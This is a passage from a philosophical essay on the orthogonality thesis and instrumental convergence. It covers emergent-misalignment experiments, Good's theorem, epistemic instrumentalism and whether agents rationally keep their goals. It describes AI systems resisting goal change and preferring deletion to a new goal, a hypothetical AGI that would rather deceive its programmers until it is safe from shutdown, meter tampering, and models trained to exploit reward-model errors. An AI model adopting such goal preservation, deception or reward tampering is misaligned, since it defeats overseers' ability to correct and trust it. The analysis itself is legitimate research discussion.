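The pattern worked in the misaligned model, so the bad training had changed how much honesty affected the answers without destroying the model's way of representing honesty. The treated model became more honest than the original but remained much more misaligned, so honesty and alignment are also at least partly separate.

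These results give the structural claim some support. A model's character can depend on something narrower than all its knowledge, which experimenters can strengthen or weaken without reteaching the model facts about the world. But a pattern associated with honesty or malice differs from a utility function. It influences how a model answers many kinds of question, but no one has shown that it specifies an outcome the model is trying to bring about.

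### Ability, consistency and odd objectives

To test the tendency claim properly, researchers need to know what happens to a model's abilities when its values change. The experiments with insecure code leave this unclear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. The same answers can also score quite differently when the judge or the threshold changes. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine may have become malicious or worse at medicine. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that researchers have found several ways to realign such models quickly, which would be surprising if the training had ruined their abilities.

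Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether preferences change as language models become more capable. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The utility functions fitted larger models' choices better, and those choices contained fewer circles like Maurice's, as Taylor's argument about consistency would predict. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which counts against the tendency claim for these models. However, intelligence may not be the cause of this similarity, because the models' developers used much of the same text and similar methods of safety training.

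In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model an odd objective. They taught it about various errors that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, make, and trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. It used its general knowledge to pursue a peculiar end, as we would expect if the possibility claim is true. But the experiment tested whether auditors could discover the objective, so it does not show whether having such an objective makes a model less capable.

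### Trained behaviour and final goals

Not all of these models should be described as having acquired new final goals. A model that praises a dictator in one answer out of five does not reach the same outcome reliably enough to have a goal, even by Armstrong's loose test. It may be imitating a villain for a paragraph, and describing what it would do with power is not an attempt to get it.

Consistent behaviour would not settle the matter either. Suppose a program learns to find a piece of yellow cheese in a maze and does so every time. If someone then puts white cheese in one corner and a yellow ball in another, the program may go to the ball. Until then, wanting cheese and wanting yellow things would have led to the same behaviour.

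*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found something similar in large models. The experimenters trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair the damage, as a developer might, by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. This greatly reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but even after all 10,000 examples, the models occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. A developer who tested a repaired model only on the standard questions would have concluded that it had good values, while one who used only the coding prompts might have concluded that it was secretly malicious. Neither developer would have had enough evidence to say what the model's final goal was, or that it had one.

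## Whether rational belief depends on what an agent wants

An agent's goals affect what it believes. A geologist and a birdwatcher who walk up the same hill return with different beliefs because they looked at different things. Philosophers disagree about whether goals also affect what it is rational to believe about something they both saw. If goals do, two flawless reasoners with the same evidence could properly reach different conclusions because they wanted different things, and nobody could describe an agent's epistemic rationality without mentioning its goals.

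Epistemic instrumentalists treat epistemic rationality as a kind of instrumental rationality. On their view, a person ought to believe what her evidence supports because doing so serves her ends, just as she ought to carry an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. *Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* (2025) contrasts them with intrinsicalists, who think it is a basic fact, with no further explanation, that we ought to believe what our evidence supports.

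### True beliefs as means

Instrumentalists have to say which ends rational belief serves. Richard Foley proposed the goal of now believing truths and not now believing falsehoods, and W. V. Quine called the theory of rational belief "the technology of truth-seeking". McGrath explains in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* that such proposals seem incomplete because they give no reason to seek truth, and one could equally define a technology of acquiring false beliefs. If the requirements of rational belief apply only to people who want the truth, anyone who doesn't want it is free to ignore them.

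A goal of having true beliefs could also give an agent reason to hold false ones. Suppose a library will admit a scholar only if she sincerely believes, against her evidence, that its founder wrote *Hamlet*, and she would learn ten thousand truths inside. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects that theories that derive rational belief from the value of true belief permit implausible trades of this kind. Foley's word "now" rules out the library case, because the truths would come later, but the problem returns if one false belief brings many true ones at the same moment.

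Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic normativity*, based the requirements of rational belief on desires of any kind. Anyone who wants something has to compare the costs and benefits of different ways of getting it, and false beliefs make that comparison unreliable. So anyone who cares about anything has a reason to form beliefs in ways that tend to produce true ones, even if they do not care about truth itself. The requirements would then depend on desires but still apply to everyone who has any.

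Kornblith was answering Stephen Stich, who thought we should use whatever ways of thinking best serve what we value. A Harvard University seminar handout describes Kornblith's example of two minds that must choose a toaster, one good at forming true beliefs and the other good at forming beliefs that bring happiness. The first mind will correctly identify the best toaster. If the second believes a different toaster is best, it will buy a worse one, which is a poor way to pursue happiness.

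McGrath replies that the two minds could agree about toasters. A mind built for happiness could have accurate beliefs about toasters, steep drops and oncoming cars, and still believe against the evidence that it belongs to the most popular person in the neighbourhood. For some people this would work better than accuracy about everything. McGrath therefore thinks Kornblith partly explains why we should care about having accurate beliefs in general, but not why a particular piece of evidence is a reason to believe a particular thing.

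Kornblith's argument explains why a paperclip machine would want to be good at metallurgy, but it does not show that the machine has any reason to follow its evidence on subjects irrelevant to paperclips.

### A film one has not seen

Thomas Kelly's 2003 critique of instrumentalism relies on subjects of that sort. Suppose a man is going to see a film tonight and does not want to know how it ends. A colleague who has seen it tells him. Believing her serves none of his goals and frustrates one of them, but he now has excellent evidence about the ending. If he persuades himself that she was probably making it up, he is reasoning badly, even if he enjoys the film more as a result.

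An instrumentalist could say that the man wants the truth about the film but wants to be surprised even more. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, which reviews Kelly's argument and the replies to it, points out that this does not cover facts about which a person has no wishes. Kelly's examples include whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed and whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Someone who does not care about either but reads a reliable biography still has a reason to believe what it reports.

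One reply is that trivial truths help us reach important ones. They sometimes do, but Kelly says he has no goal that true beliefs on such subjects would help him achieve. Another reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who has a belief shares that aim. Kelly compares this to arguing that everyone who has a heart aims to have one that pumps blood, because hearts aim to pump blood. The second reply also doesn't cover someone who has evidence about Humphrey's family but has not yet formed a belief.

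Instrumentalists could assess a person's beliefs by how well they would serve the goal of truth, whether or not she has that goal, as a spectator might assess a chess move by someone who is trying to lose. Kelly answers that this is no longer instrumental rationality, which depends on the goals a person actually has. The handout adds the more basic difficulty that instrumental rationality governs what we intend, and a belief is not an intention. Someone who wants to know about Russell's hands should intend to look the matter up. Once she has read the answer, she does not need to choose to believe it as a further means to her end.

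Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, accepts that following the evidence is not always useful, and concludes that people do not always have a reason to do it. He compares accuracy to health. Few people want to be healthy only for its own sake, but health helps with nearly everything else, so we tell people to eat vegetables without first asking what they want. On his view, accurate beliefs are useful even more widely, so we have acquired the habit of treating evidence as a reason for everybody, and this is a mistake only in very unusual cases.

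Willoughby tests this with the example of Max, who missed the last episode of his favourite television series and hears from a colleague that a character died. Max has ordinary reasons to believe her, because he wants her respect and she might feel distrusted if he didn't. Willoughby then imagines Idealized Max, whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Philosophers usually judge that even Idealized Max has a reason to believe his colleague. Willoughby disagrees and says Idealized Max is neither epistemically rational nor irrational when he ignores what she told him.

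This position is consistent, and Willoughby defends it partly by arguing that his opponents must believe in a suspicious coincidence, in which people learned to value following the evidence because it was useful, and following it also turned out to matter for an unrelated reason. But the two reasons may be related, since good evidence indicates what is true, and that is also why following it is usually useful.

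The paperclip machine resembles Idealized Max in having only one final goal, but its goal is about the world. It will need to predict prices, metals, weather and people, so accuracy is useful to it for almost the same reasons it is useful to us. Willoughby and Kelly disagree about whether the machine has a reason to follow its evidence when accuracy is useless to it. They can still agree about what the evidence supports, and Willoughby allows that we can describe Idealized Max as failing to believe what the evidence supports. On either view, changing the machine's goal would not change what a given body of evidence supports.

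### What to believe and what to find out

Kelly, in *Online Papers*, calls being good at theoretical reasoning a "hybrid virtue" because it requires sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. A detective needs evidence to conclude that the butler did it. She also needs to decide whom to question next, which depends on what she is trying to find out and how much time she has.

Suppose somebody has tossed a red coin and a blue coin and covered them both, and each has a probability of 0.5 of showing heads. Ruth will receive 1 if she correctly guesses how the red coin landed, and Ben will receive 1 if he correctly guesses how the blue one landed. They care only about the payment. A test would show both of them how the red coin landed.

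| | Ruth (red coin) | Ben (blue coin) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected payment with the test | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the test | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of red heads if the test shows heads | 1 | 1 |

Ruth should pay anything up to 0.5 for the test, while Ben should pay nothing. But once they have seen the result, they should believe the same thing about the red coin. If Ben still gave heads a probability of 0.5 because he had no money on it, he would be mistaken about the coin.

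The same holds if the test is right only 80% of the time. It is then worth 0.3 to Ruth, because it raises her chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, and it is still worth nothing to Ben. Both should give a probability of 0.8 to the result the test showed.

In practice, goals affect beliefs by affecting which evidence an agent collects. Kelly discusses a psychological finding that two people who disagree about a question, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, tend to disagree even more after seeing the same mixed evidence. If each looks for flaws in the study she dislikes but not in the other, they end up with different evidence. Their disagreement could then grow even if each responds correctly to every flaw she finds, rather than believing what suits her. But she would still be at fault if she forgot how selectively she had searched, because a flaw is weaker evidence against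 a study if she would have found similar flaws in any study she examined as closely.

A paperclip machine could therefore be epistemically rational and very ignorant. It might know nothing about the history of opera because it has no reason to learn about it, just as Ben has no reason to investigate the red coin. If somebody told it when Verdi died, it should believe them as readily as a music critic would.

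### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note on why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage with demonstrating the result.

Let *a* be an action and *e* a possible result of looking at the evidence. EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of *a* for an agent that has seen *e* and updated its probabilities. If the agent acts without looking, the best it can expect is

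V(act now) = max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*), summed over every result *e*.

If it looks first and then chooses, it can expect

V(look first) = Σ P(*e*) · max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*), summed over every result *e*.

The proof has three steps.

1. Call the action that the agent would choose without looking *b*. Its expected utility before looking is the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how probable each result is.
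2. After any particular result, the agent's best action is at least as good as *b*, because it can still choose *b*.
3. The average of the best actions is therefore at least as high as the average for *b*, so V(look first) is at least as high as V(act now).

Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make a different action better than *b*. With the test that is right 80% of the time, Ruth's best action is to guess whatever it shows, which gives her an expected payment of 0.8 after either result. If she had to guess heads regardless of the result, her expected payment would be 0.8 when the test showed heads and 0.2 when it showed tails, an average of 0.5.

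The proof is the same whether the utility function ranks outcomes by paperclips, suffering or human happiness. Two agents with opposite goals, such as Caligula and a doctor who wants to relieve suffering, may both have a reason to learn how nerves work. They also have an instrumental reason to interpret the evidence correctly. For example, if Ruth took the test's result as evidence for the opposite conclusion, she would guess correctly only 20% of the time.

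Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, uses Good's proof to justify basing our probabilities on all our evidence, but appeals to epistemic rather than practical benefits. The coins show how this could work. Suppose we measure a belief's inaccuracy by the square of the difference between its probability for heads and the truth, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A probability of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 however the coin landed. The 80% test lowers the expected inaccuracy to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Ben's beliefs about the red coin improve as much as Ruth's, although only she can expect to earn anything from the improvement.

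The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Looking costs no money, time, effort or memory.
- Looking changes the agent's beliefs but not how well any action would turn out.
- Every action that was available before is still available afterwards.
- The agent will update correctly on what it sees and then choose by the same utility function.
- The agent does not care what it believes, except as a means to something else.

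Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of whatever it learns. Graves showed that the result still holds when the evidence is uncertain, as when a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight makes it more probable that the cloth is green. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Schwarz is right if the conclusion is stated as a general truth about learning, because real situations often violate those assumptions.

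The assumption that learning uses no resources is almost always false. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and that an agent may prefer to know less if learning takes effort or storage space. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

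Bostrom applies the same reasoning to consistency. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker could sell it two tickets for 0.6 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The agent would pay 1.2 and receive 1 whatever the weather. But Bostrom notes that an agent which never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, would lose little by remaining inconsistent. So the usefulness of accurate belief gives each agent a reason to be accurate where mistakes would seriously set back its goals, but doesn't give every agent a reason to be fully epistemically rational.

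### When ignorance or error is useful

Goals about one's own beliefs are the clearest exception to the theorem. Suppose a machine's final goal is to be certain that a trillion paperclips exist. Altering its own memory would probably be much easier than building the factories. If the machine were excellent at means-end reasoning, it would therefore make its own beliefs less accurate, and any further evidence about the true number would threaten its goal.

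A machine that wants a trillion paperclips to exist gains nothing by believing that they do, since the belief would not create any. AIXI, the idealised agent that would tamper with its paperclip camera to get more reward, would not be deceiving itself either, because it could know that the count was false and still want the reward. Only goals about belief set instrumental rationality directly against epistemic rationality. The claim that an agent could be fully rational in both senses whatever its goal therefore needs another exception, alongside Armstrong's for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. This exception does not favour human goals, since a machine that wanted only to believe that people were happy would face the same conflict.

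False beliefs can also help an agent achieve goals that are not about belief. Suppose a climber has to jump across a gap. If she judges her chances accurately, her probability of landing safely is 0.6. If she feels certain of success, she jumps better and the probability rises to 0.8, although her certainty is still inaccurate because she could fall. Her case violates the assumption that beliefs do not affect how well actions turn out.

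If a hypnotist could make her certain, it would be instrumentally rational for her to accept his help. Her certainty would still not be epistemically rational, since nothing she knew would support it. This is hard to explain if epistemic rationality is believing whatever best serves one's goals, because her certainty serves hers very well. To describe what she gives up for safety, we need a standard for beliefs that does not depend on what she wants.

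It is not rational to seek knowledge one expects to be harmful, but that does not show that there is no conflict. The man whose colleague told him the end of the film did not seek the information, and he still has to believe or disbelieve it.

Bostrom also mentions agents that are transparent to others. Suppose that learning the combination of a safe would save a bank guard trouble worth 1 unit of utility. Robbers with a reliable lie detector leave alone guards who do not know the combination, but attack those who do with a probability of 0.1. If an attack would reduce his utility by 50, learning the combination changes his expected utility by 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4. Pretending not to know it would not help, because the robbers would detect the lie. Machines whose makers or rivals can inspect their memories may often be in the same position.

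The guard can avoid learning the combination without being epistemically irrational, because he is only choosing not to find something out. If he overheard it and then convinced himself that he had misheard, his belief would be irrational, though he might be better off.

### The bank on Saturday

Some philosophers think that practical interests affect knowledge itself. Keith DeRose introduced a well-known kind of example. Anna wants to pay in a cheque on Friday afternoon, but the queue is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and is 95% confident that it will be open tomorrow. If she queues today, she loses 1. If she leaves and the bank is closed tomorrow, she loses 2 if nothing is urgent, but 1,000 if the delay makes her miss a mortgage payment.

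If nothing is urgent, leaving has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so she should go home. If the mortgage is due, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so she should queue. Many people would also say that when little is at stake she knows the bank will be open, but that when she might lose her house she doesn't, even though her memory is the same in both cases.

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that what is at stake for a person can affect whether she knows something, or is justified in believing it. Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended versions of it. A simple argument for the view is that people may rely on what they know when they decide what to do. Anna should not rely on the bank being open when her house is at risk, so in that case she does not know that it will be open. When nothing is urgent, she may rely on it, and if the bank will in fact be open,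 she knows that it will be.

One reply is that knowing something may not entitle a person to rely on it. Kelly proposes that a person should take something for granted only if she knows it is true and taking it for granted has a higher expected utility than not doing so. Anna might meet the first condition in both cases but fail the second when the mortgage is due. The stakes would then affect how she should plan, as everyone agrees they do, without affecting what she knows.

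DeRose's own explanation was that people apply a higher standard for the word "know" in some conversations than in others. They use the word more strictly when discussing the mortgage, so "Anna knows" can be true in one conversation and false in another even though nothing about Anna has changed.

Even if pragmatic encroachment is correct, it need not affect probabilities. Anna's 0.95 appears in both calculations, and only the stakes differ. If the stakes changed the probability too, she would need two probabilities for the same event when she had to make a small decision and a large one at once. Suppose she bets a friend a penny that the bank will be open while she is deciding about the mortgage. She would need one probability that the bank will be open for the bet and another for the mortgage decision.

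An agent's wants have more influence on when it is reasonable to move from a high probability to a plain belief. William James pointed out that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and people may weigh the two differently. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −*c*, and suspending judgement is worth 0. Believing something is then worthwhile if its probability is above *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone whose *c* is 1 will believe anything more probable than 0.5, while someone whose *c* is 19 will wait until the probability is above 0.95. If both give a claim a probability of 0.9, only the first will believe it.

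This fits Kelly's separate argument that evidence can be permissive, meaning that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude. But the difference between these two people comes from how much they mind being wrong, and giving either of them the goal of making paperclips would not change it. An agent that acts directly on probabilities also does not need plain beliefs.

### Evidence about right and wrong

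If there are moral facts, a machine with excellent evidence for them would be epistemically irrational not to believe them. On Kelly's view, this would be true even if the machine cared only about paperclips. It is less clear that the machine would have such evidence.

Consistency alone would not lead an agent to believe that killing people for their iron is wrong. The rules of probability require certainty about logical truths, such as that it will either rain or not rain. They do not determine how probable it is that the killing is wrong, unless moral truths are logical ones, which few philosophers think. Suppose three machines follow these rules and meet evidence that is 20 times more likely if the killing is wrong than if it isn't. A machine that began with a probability of 0.5 that the killing is wrong would raise this to about 0.95. One that began with 0.01 would reach only about 0.17,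 and one that began with 0 would stay there.

A moral realist can say that some starting points are unreasonable even if they are consistent. Science seems to need a similar restriction. Someone could consistently expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, and we would still think him irrational. But the restriction science needs is about the regularity of nature, and the realist needs another about right and wrong. The machine will also find plenty of evidence that people have moral convictions. If it can fully explain these convictions by human sympathy and upbringing, the fact that people hold them may not be much evidence that they are true.

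Kelly's view also creates a difficulty for followers of Hume. Some of them reject reasons that apply to people regardless of what they want, because they find such reasons mysterious. If evidence gives Idealized Max a reason to believe his colleague, some reasons do not depend on desire, and their general objection fails. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, and *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* notes that people often adopt instrumentalism about belief to resist it. The argument removes an objection to the view that some final goals are irrational, but it does not show that any are, because someone could accept that evidence gives everybody reasons for belief and still deny that anything comparable gives everybody reasons to want one thing over another.

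A machine may also have no reason to look into morality. In the earlier example, it can mine iron under a town, for 1,000 million paperclips, or in the desert, for 980 million. If the machine values only paperclips, learning whether killing the inhabitants is wrong would not change its choice. By Good's reasoning, the answer is therefore worth nothing to it, just as the red coin was worth nothing to Ben.

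If the score again includes the deduction of 50 million for a wrong plan, and the machine gives a probability of 0.5 that the killing is wrong, mining under the town has an expected score of 975 million. Without further inquiry, the machine therefore chooses the desert, which scores 980 million. If it could find out the truth first, it would choose the desert if the killing was wrong and the town if it wasn't, for an expected score of 990 million. It would therefore give up as much as 10 million paperclips for the answer. It has this reason to study ethics because its goal already refers to right and wrong.

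If moral judgements motivate by themselves, as internalists believe, a machine that counts only paperclips may even have a reason to avoid investigating ethics. Suppose it expects that if it became convinced the killing was wrong, it would start deducting the 50 million and choose the desert. Judged by its present goal, inquiry then carries an even chance of losing 20 million paperclips, an expected loss of 10 million. Good's theorem does not apply, because the inquiry might change the machine's utility function before it chooses. Epistemic rationality would require the machine to believe whatever its evidence supported, but would not require it to investigate ethics.

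## Whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

A machine that values only paperclips may do well to avoid thinking about ethics, because it would make fewer paperclips if its values changed. If rationality requires every agent to protect its goals in this way, a rational agent must keep whatever final goals it starts with, and we shouldn't expect it to reason its way to better ones. But if an agent can rationally drop a final goal, it might stop valuing paperclips, whether through gradual drift or reasoning, without making a mistake.

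### A pill that changes the goal

Suppose someone offers the paperclip machine a software update that will make it want thumbtacks instead. If it refuses, it will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips over the next ten years. If it accepts, it will make 1,200 tonnes of thumbtacks and no paperclips. It would be very pleased with the thumbtacks afterwards, but it has to choose while it wants only paperclips, so refusing scores 1,000 and accepting scores 0.

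The expected-utility formula treats taking a pill that changes the machine's goal as one more action. The new goal affects the probabilities of outcomes because it changes what the machine will do later, but the machine still ranks those outcomes by its old utility function. People often reason the same way. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop loving his daughter, even if he were told that he would live contentedly without her afterwards.

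Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity." He counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have. His argument, which applies only to final goals, is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping their goals is in a sense more basic than survival. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips must choose between continuing to run with a new goal of making thumbtacks, and letting its owners delete it and run a copy that still has the paperclip goal. Given its present goal, it should choose deletion.

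The argument assumes that the goal extends into the future. Somebody who wants only to finish today's crossword loses nothing if her goals change tomorrow. But even a goal that can be completed may give an agent some reason to resist changing it. Bostrom describes a machine that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32. Each check would be worth a little less than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. A machine that expected to make these checks would have a slight reason to keep wanting 32 paperclips.

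Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases even these agents towards preserving their desires. A simple case shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose an agent will choose between two outcomes tomorrow, and its present desires give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it will choose the outcome it now values more, which is worth 2/3 on average. If new random desires replace the old ones overnight, it is equally likely to choose either outcome, so its choice is worth 1/2 on average by today's desires. With ten outcomes, the averages are about 0.91 and 0.5. So an agent with more options usually has more to lose from a change of desires.

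A bias of this kind is a tendency across many agents and choices, so an agent may still do better in some cases by changing its goals.

### Reasons to take the pill

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is social signalling. If others can see what an agent wants, they may refuse to deal with it because they expect it to cheat. The agent could then gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others verify the change.

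Others may also care about an agent's goals for their own sake, rather than for what the goals predict. A mother may want her son to love music, and he may try to learn to love it to please her. Bostrom adds that an agent might instead want to frustrate such preferences, as the son might if he were angry with his mother.

An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. A hard-hearted man may want to become compassionate. If that is one of his final goals, taking a pill that made him compassionate would help him achieve it, even though he would then spend money on strangers that he now prefers to keep.

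The remaining reason is that storing a goal uses resources. Suppose the machine's definition of a paperclip includes a long clause about clips made of antimatter. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and if it does, a machine without it will lose the equivalent of a million paperclips. The expected loss from deleting it is therefore one paperclip. If the freed memory lets the machine make 50 more, it should delete the clause.

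All four cases are exceptions to the conclusion that agents will keep their goals, but they rest on the same reasoning, because the agent still judges the change by the goals it already has. No agent in these cases adopts a new goal merely because the new goal is better.

The hard-hearted man comes closest to doing that. A machine could likewise have the final goal of acquiring whatever goals are most worth having, and then reason its way to goals very different from the ones it started with. But this illustrates one side of Petersen's dilemma about learning final goals, since the machine would base every change on a standard that stayed the same.

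In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a reason to change goals that depends on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what performing it would indicate about the world. Suppose an agent believes the universe contains many others much like itself. If it decided to care about them, that would be evidence that they had decided to care about it, so it might adopt an altruistic goal. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had the altruistic one.

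Human beings seem to give up goals much more casually than this suggests. Bostrom explains that we often don't know exactly what our final goals are, so an apparent change of goal may be a change in our beliefs about it. He recognises that this doesn't cover every case. A woman who doesn't like children may decide to have one, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps she already wants to be someone who loves another person in that way, or wants the experience of being a parent, which requires her values to change.

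These explanations are believable for many parents. But one could invent such a prior goal for anyone whose goals change, much as Maurice could redescribe his choices until they fitted a consistent ranking. Suppose a woman whose main concern is her career has a child mainly because her husband wants one, knowing that she will soon care less about her career. Bostrom's argument implies that she has a reason to hesitate, but not that she is irrational if she goes ahead, because her wish to please her husband may be the stronger reason.

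### Changing a goal in order to be trusted

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the signalling case into an argument against one form of the orthogonality thesis. They expect that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability or better across many kinds of task, would usually change its utility function only if three conditions hold. The change must leave the AGI better off by its old utility function, the AGI must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

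Their main example is a game between an AGI and Alice, who can supply enough steel to make 100 paperclips. The AGI promises to pay her afterwards with resources that could otherwise make 30. Once it has the steel, it would get more paperclips by keeping the payment, so Alice cannot rely on its promise if she knows its goal. The AGI could visibly add to its utility function a penalty of 50 for breaking a promise.

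| | Original goal | Goal with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Score for taking the steel and paying | 70 | 70 |
| Score for taking the steel and not paying | 100 | 50 |
| What the machine would do | Keep the payment | Pay |
| What Alice does | Refuses to supply steel | Supplies steel |
| Paperclips the machine makes | 0 | 70 |

The machine makes 70 paperclips by caring about something other than paperclips. A similar change of goals can make its threats credible. If punishing Alice would waste steel, she can ignore the threat, unless the machine has made itself want to carry out its threats even when doing so wastes steel.

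Miller and colleagues argue that a reputation is less valuable to a machine that can change its goals, which weakens another reason the machine might have to be honest, the wish to be trusted in future. A person who cheats may need years to regain trust, but the machine could alter its utility function the next day and show everyone the result. Because it would lose less by cheating, others would have less reason to rely on its reputation.

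They imagine this process going much further in a paperclip machine of human-level ability. The machine expects its programmers to turn it off, so it gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It then gives the same weight to the wishes of the rest of humanity, who might otherwise fear it, and makes its code easier to read. It also makes giving in to blackmail extremely painful to itself and lets potential blackmailers know. By the time it has the power to turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

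The machine in this story would have preferred to keep its goal and deceive people until it was safe from them. It changes its goal only because it expects deception to fail. After the change, it still tries to preserve its goal, which is now the new one. It searches its own code for any mechanism it might have hidden to restore the old goal later, because by the new goal's standards a return to the old one would be a disaster.

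Miller and colleagues reject the strong orthogonality thesis, that more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in every environment, but accept the weak thesis, that more or less any pairing is possible in some environment. (Arbital uses "strong" and "weak" differently, for whether having a strange goal makes an agent less efficient.)

An AGI far more powerful than everything around it doesn't need to care how others treat it, so it can keep any goal. If it faces a few agents that could hurt it, it will probably modify its goal somewhat. If it competes against many equals and cannot survive a slight disadvantage, it will give up nearly all of its original goal. In the last part of the story, thousands of such machines compete for the universe's resources and end up with almost the same utility function, in which paperclips have only a small weight.

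One could instead describe these cases as failures of goal-content integrity. Miller and colleagues prefer to treat them as counterexamples to orthogonality because an AGI's decision to change its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is. A less intelligent machine might not realise that its promises were worthless. However, the machine that meets Alice has both its intelligence and its original goal when it decides to change, and it changes for the sake of paperclips. Its situation only stops it from keeping both, which Bostrom's own exceptions already allow for.

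The convergence they predict also differs from what critics of the paperclip machine usually hope for. Competition favours goals that influence rivals, such as taking revenge and refusing to yield to threats. The machine in the story cares about people because it adopted that goal while they could still switch it off. A machine that people could never threaten would not have that reason to care about them.

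Miller and colleagues also discuss a machine that tampers with the meter of its own progress, much as AIXI would tamper with its paperclip camera. This looks like a change of goal that is bad by the standard of the old goal. They reply that we misidentified the machine's goal, which was a high reading all along. That may be true of a particular machine, but if we say the same whenever an agent's goal changes without a reason based on its old goal, no behaviour could count against the claim that rational agents keep their goals. We need a separate argument that an agent which simply drops its goal is irrational.

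### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, doesn't by itself require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent with ends-rationality could decide that its goal was not worth having, but people who worry about superintelligence usually assume only means-rationality.

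To simplify one of their examples, suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall, which remains half painted. The argument that she has done nothing irrational has four steps.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take suitable means only to goals that it has.
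2. On the first day, Marian has the goal, and she paints.
3. On the second day, she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time does she have the goal and neglect the means to it.

Southan and colleagues claim that an agent that abandoned its goals would not thereby violate means-rationality. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that machines will abandon their goals. Someone could therefore accept both Gallow's result about biases and the timing argument.

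The obvious reply is that Marian neglects a necessary means to her goal on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it will stay half painted unless she presses it. Similarly, a man who wants to catch tomorrow's train but throws away his ticket tonight is irrational tonight, even though he will not miss the train until the morning. A machine that takes the pill likewise still wants paperclips when it takes it.

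Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. The man who finds that he has no ticket still wants to catch the train, so he fails to achieve a goal he has. Marian no longer wants the wall to be blue by the time it fails to turn blue, so abandoning her goal can never make her fail at a goal she still has.

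This answer seems to confuse failing to achieve a goal with neglecting the means to it. Someone can choose the best means and still fail, as Marian would if lightning destroyed the wall. It is also possible to neglect the means and succeed by luck. If firefighters had carried Broome's man from the burning hotel while he sang on the windowsill, he would have lived, as he intended, but sitting there would still have been irrational. So whether Marian's decision on the first day is rational depends on how it relates to what she wants that day, even though nobody will be disappointed about the wall on the second day.

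Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* describes a view of instrumental reasons that almost all philosophers accept. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On the first day, pressing the button promotes Marian's goal, so she has a reason to press it. If she has no competing reason, it is hard to see how not pressing it could be rational.

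The timing argument is more convincing about agents that simply change their minds. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall midway through the first afternoon and puts down her brush, she never wants the wall painted while refusing to paint it, so means-rationality gives us no ground to criticise her. It does give us grounds if she arranges to stop wanting a blue wall while she still wants one. An agent could therefore lose a final goal without being instrumentally irrational, but if it foresaw the loss, it would have a reason to take precautions, as Hortense does when she hires thugs to overrule her Tuesday self.

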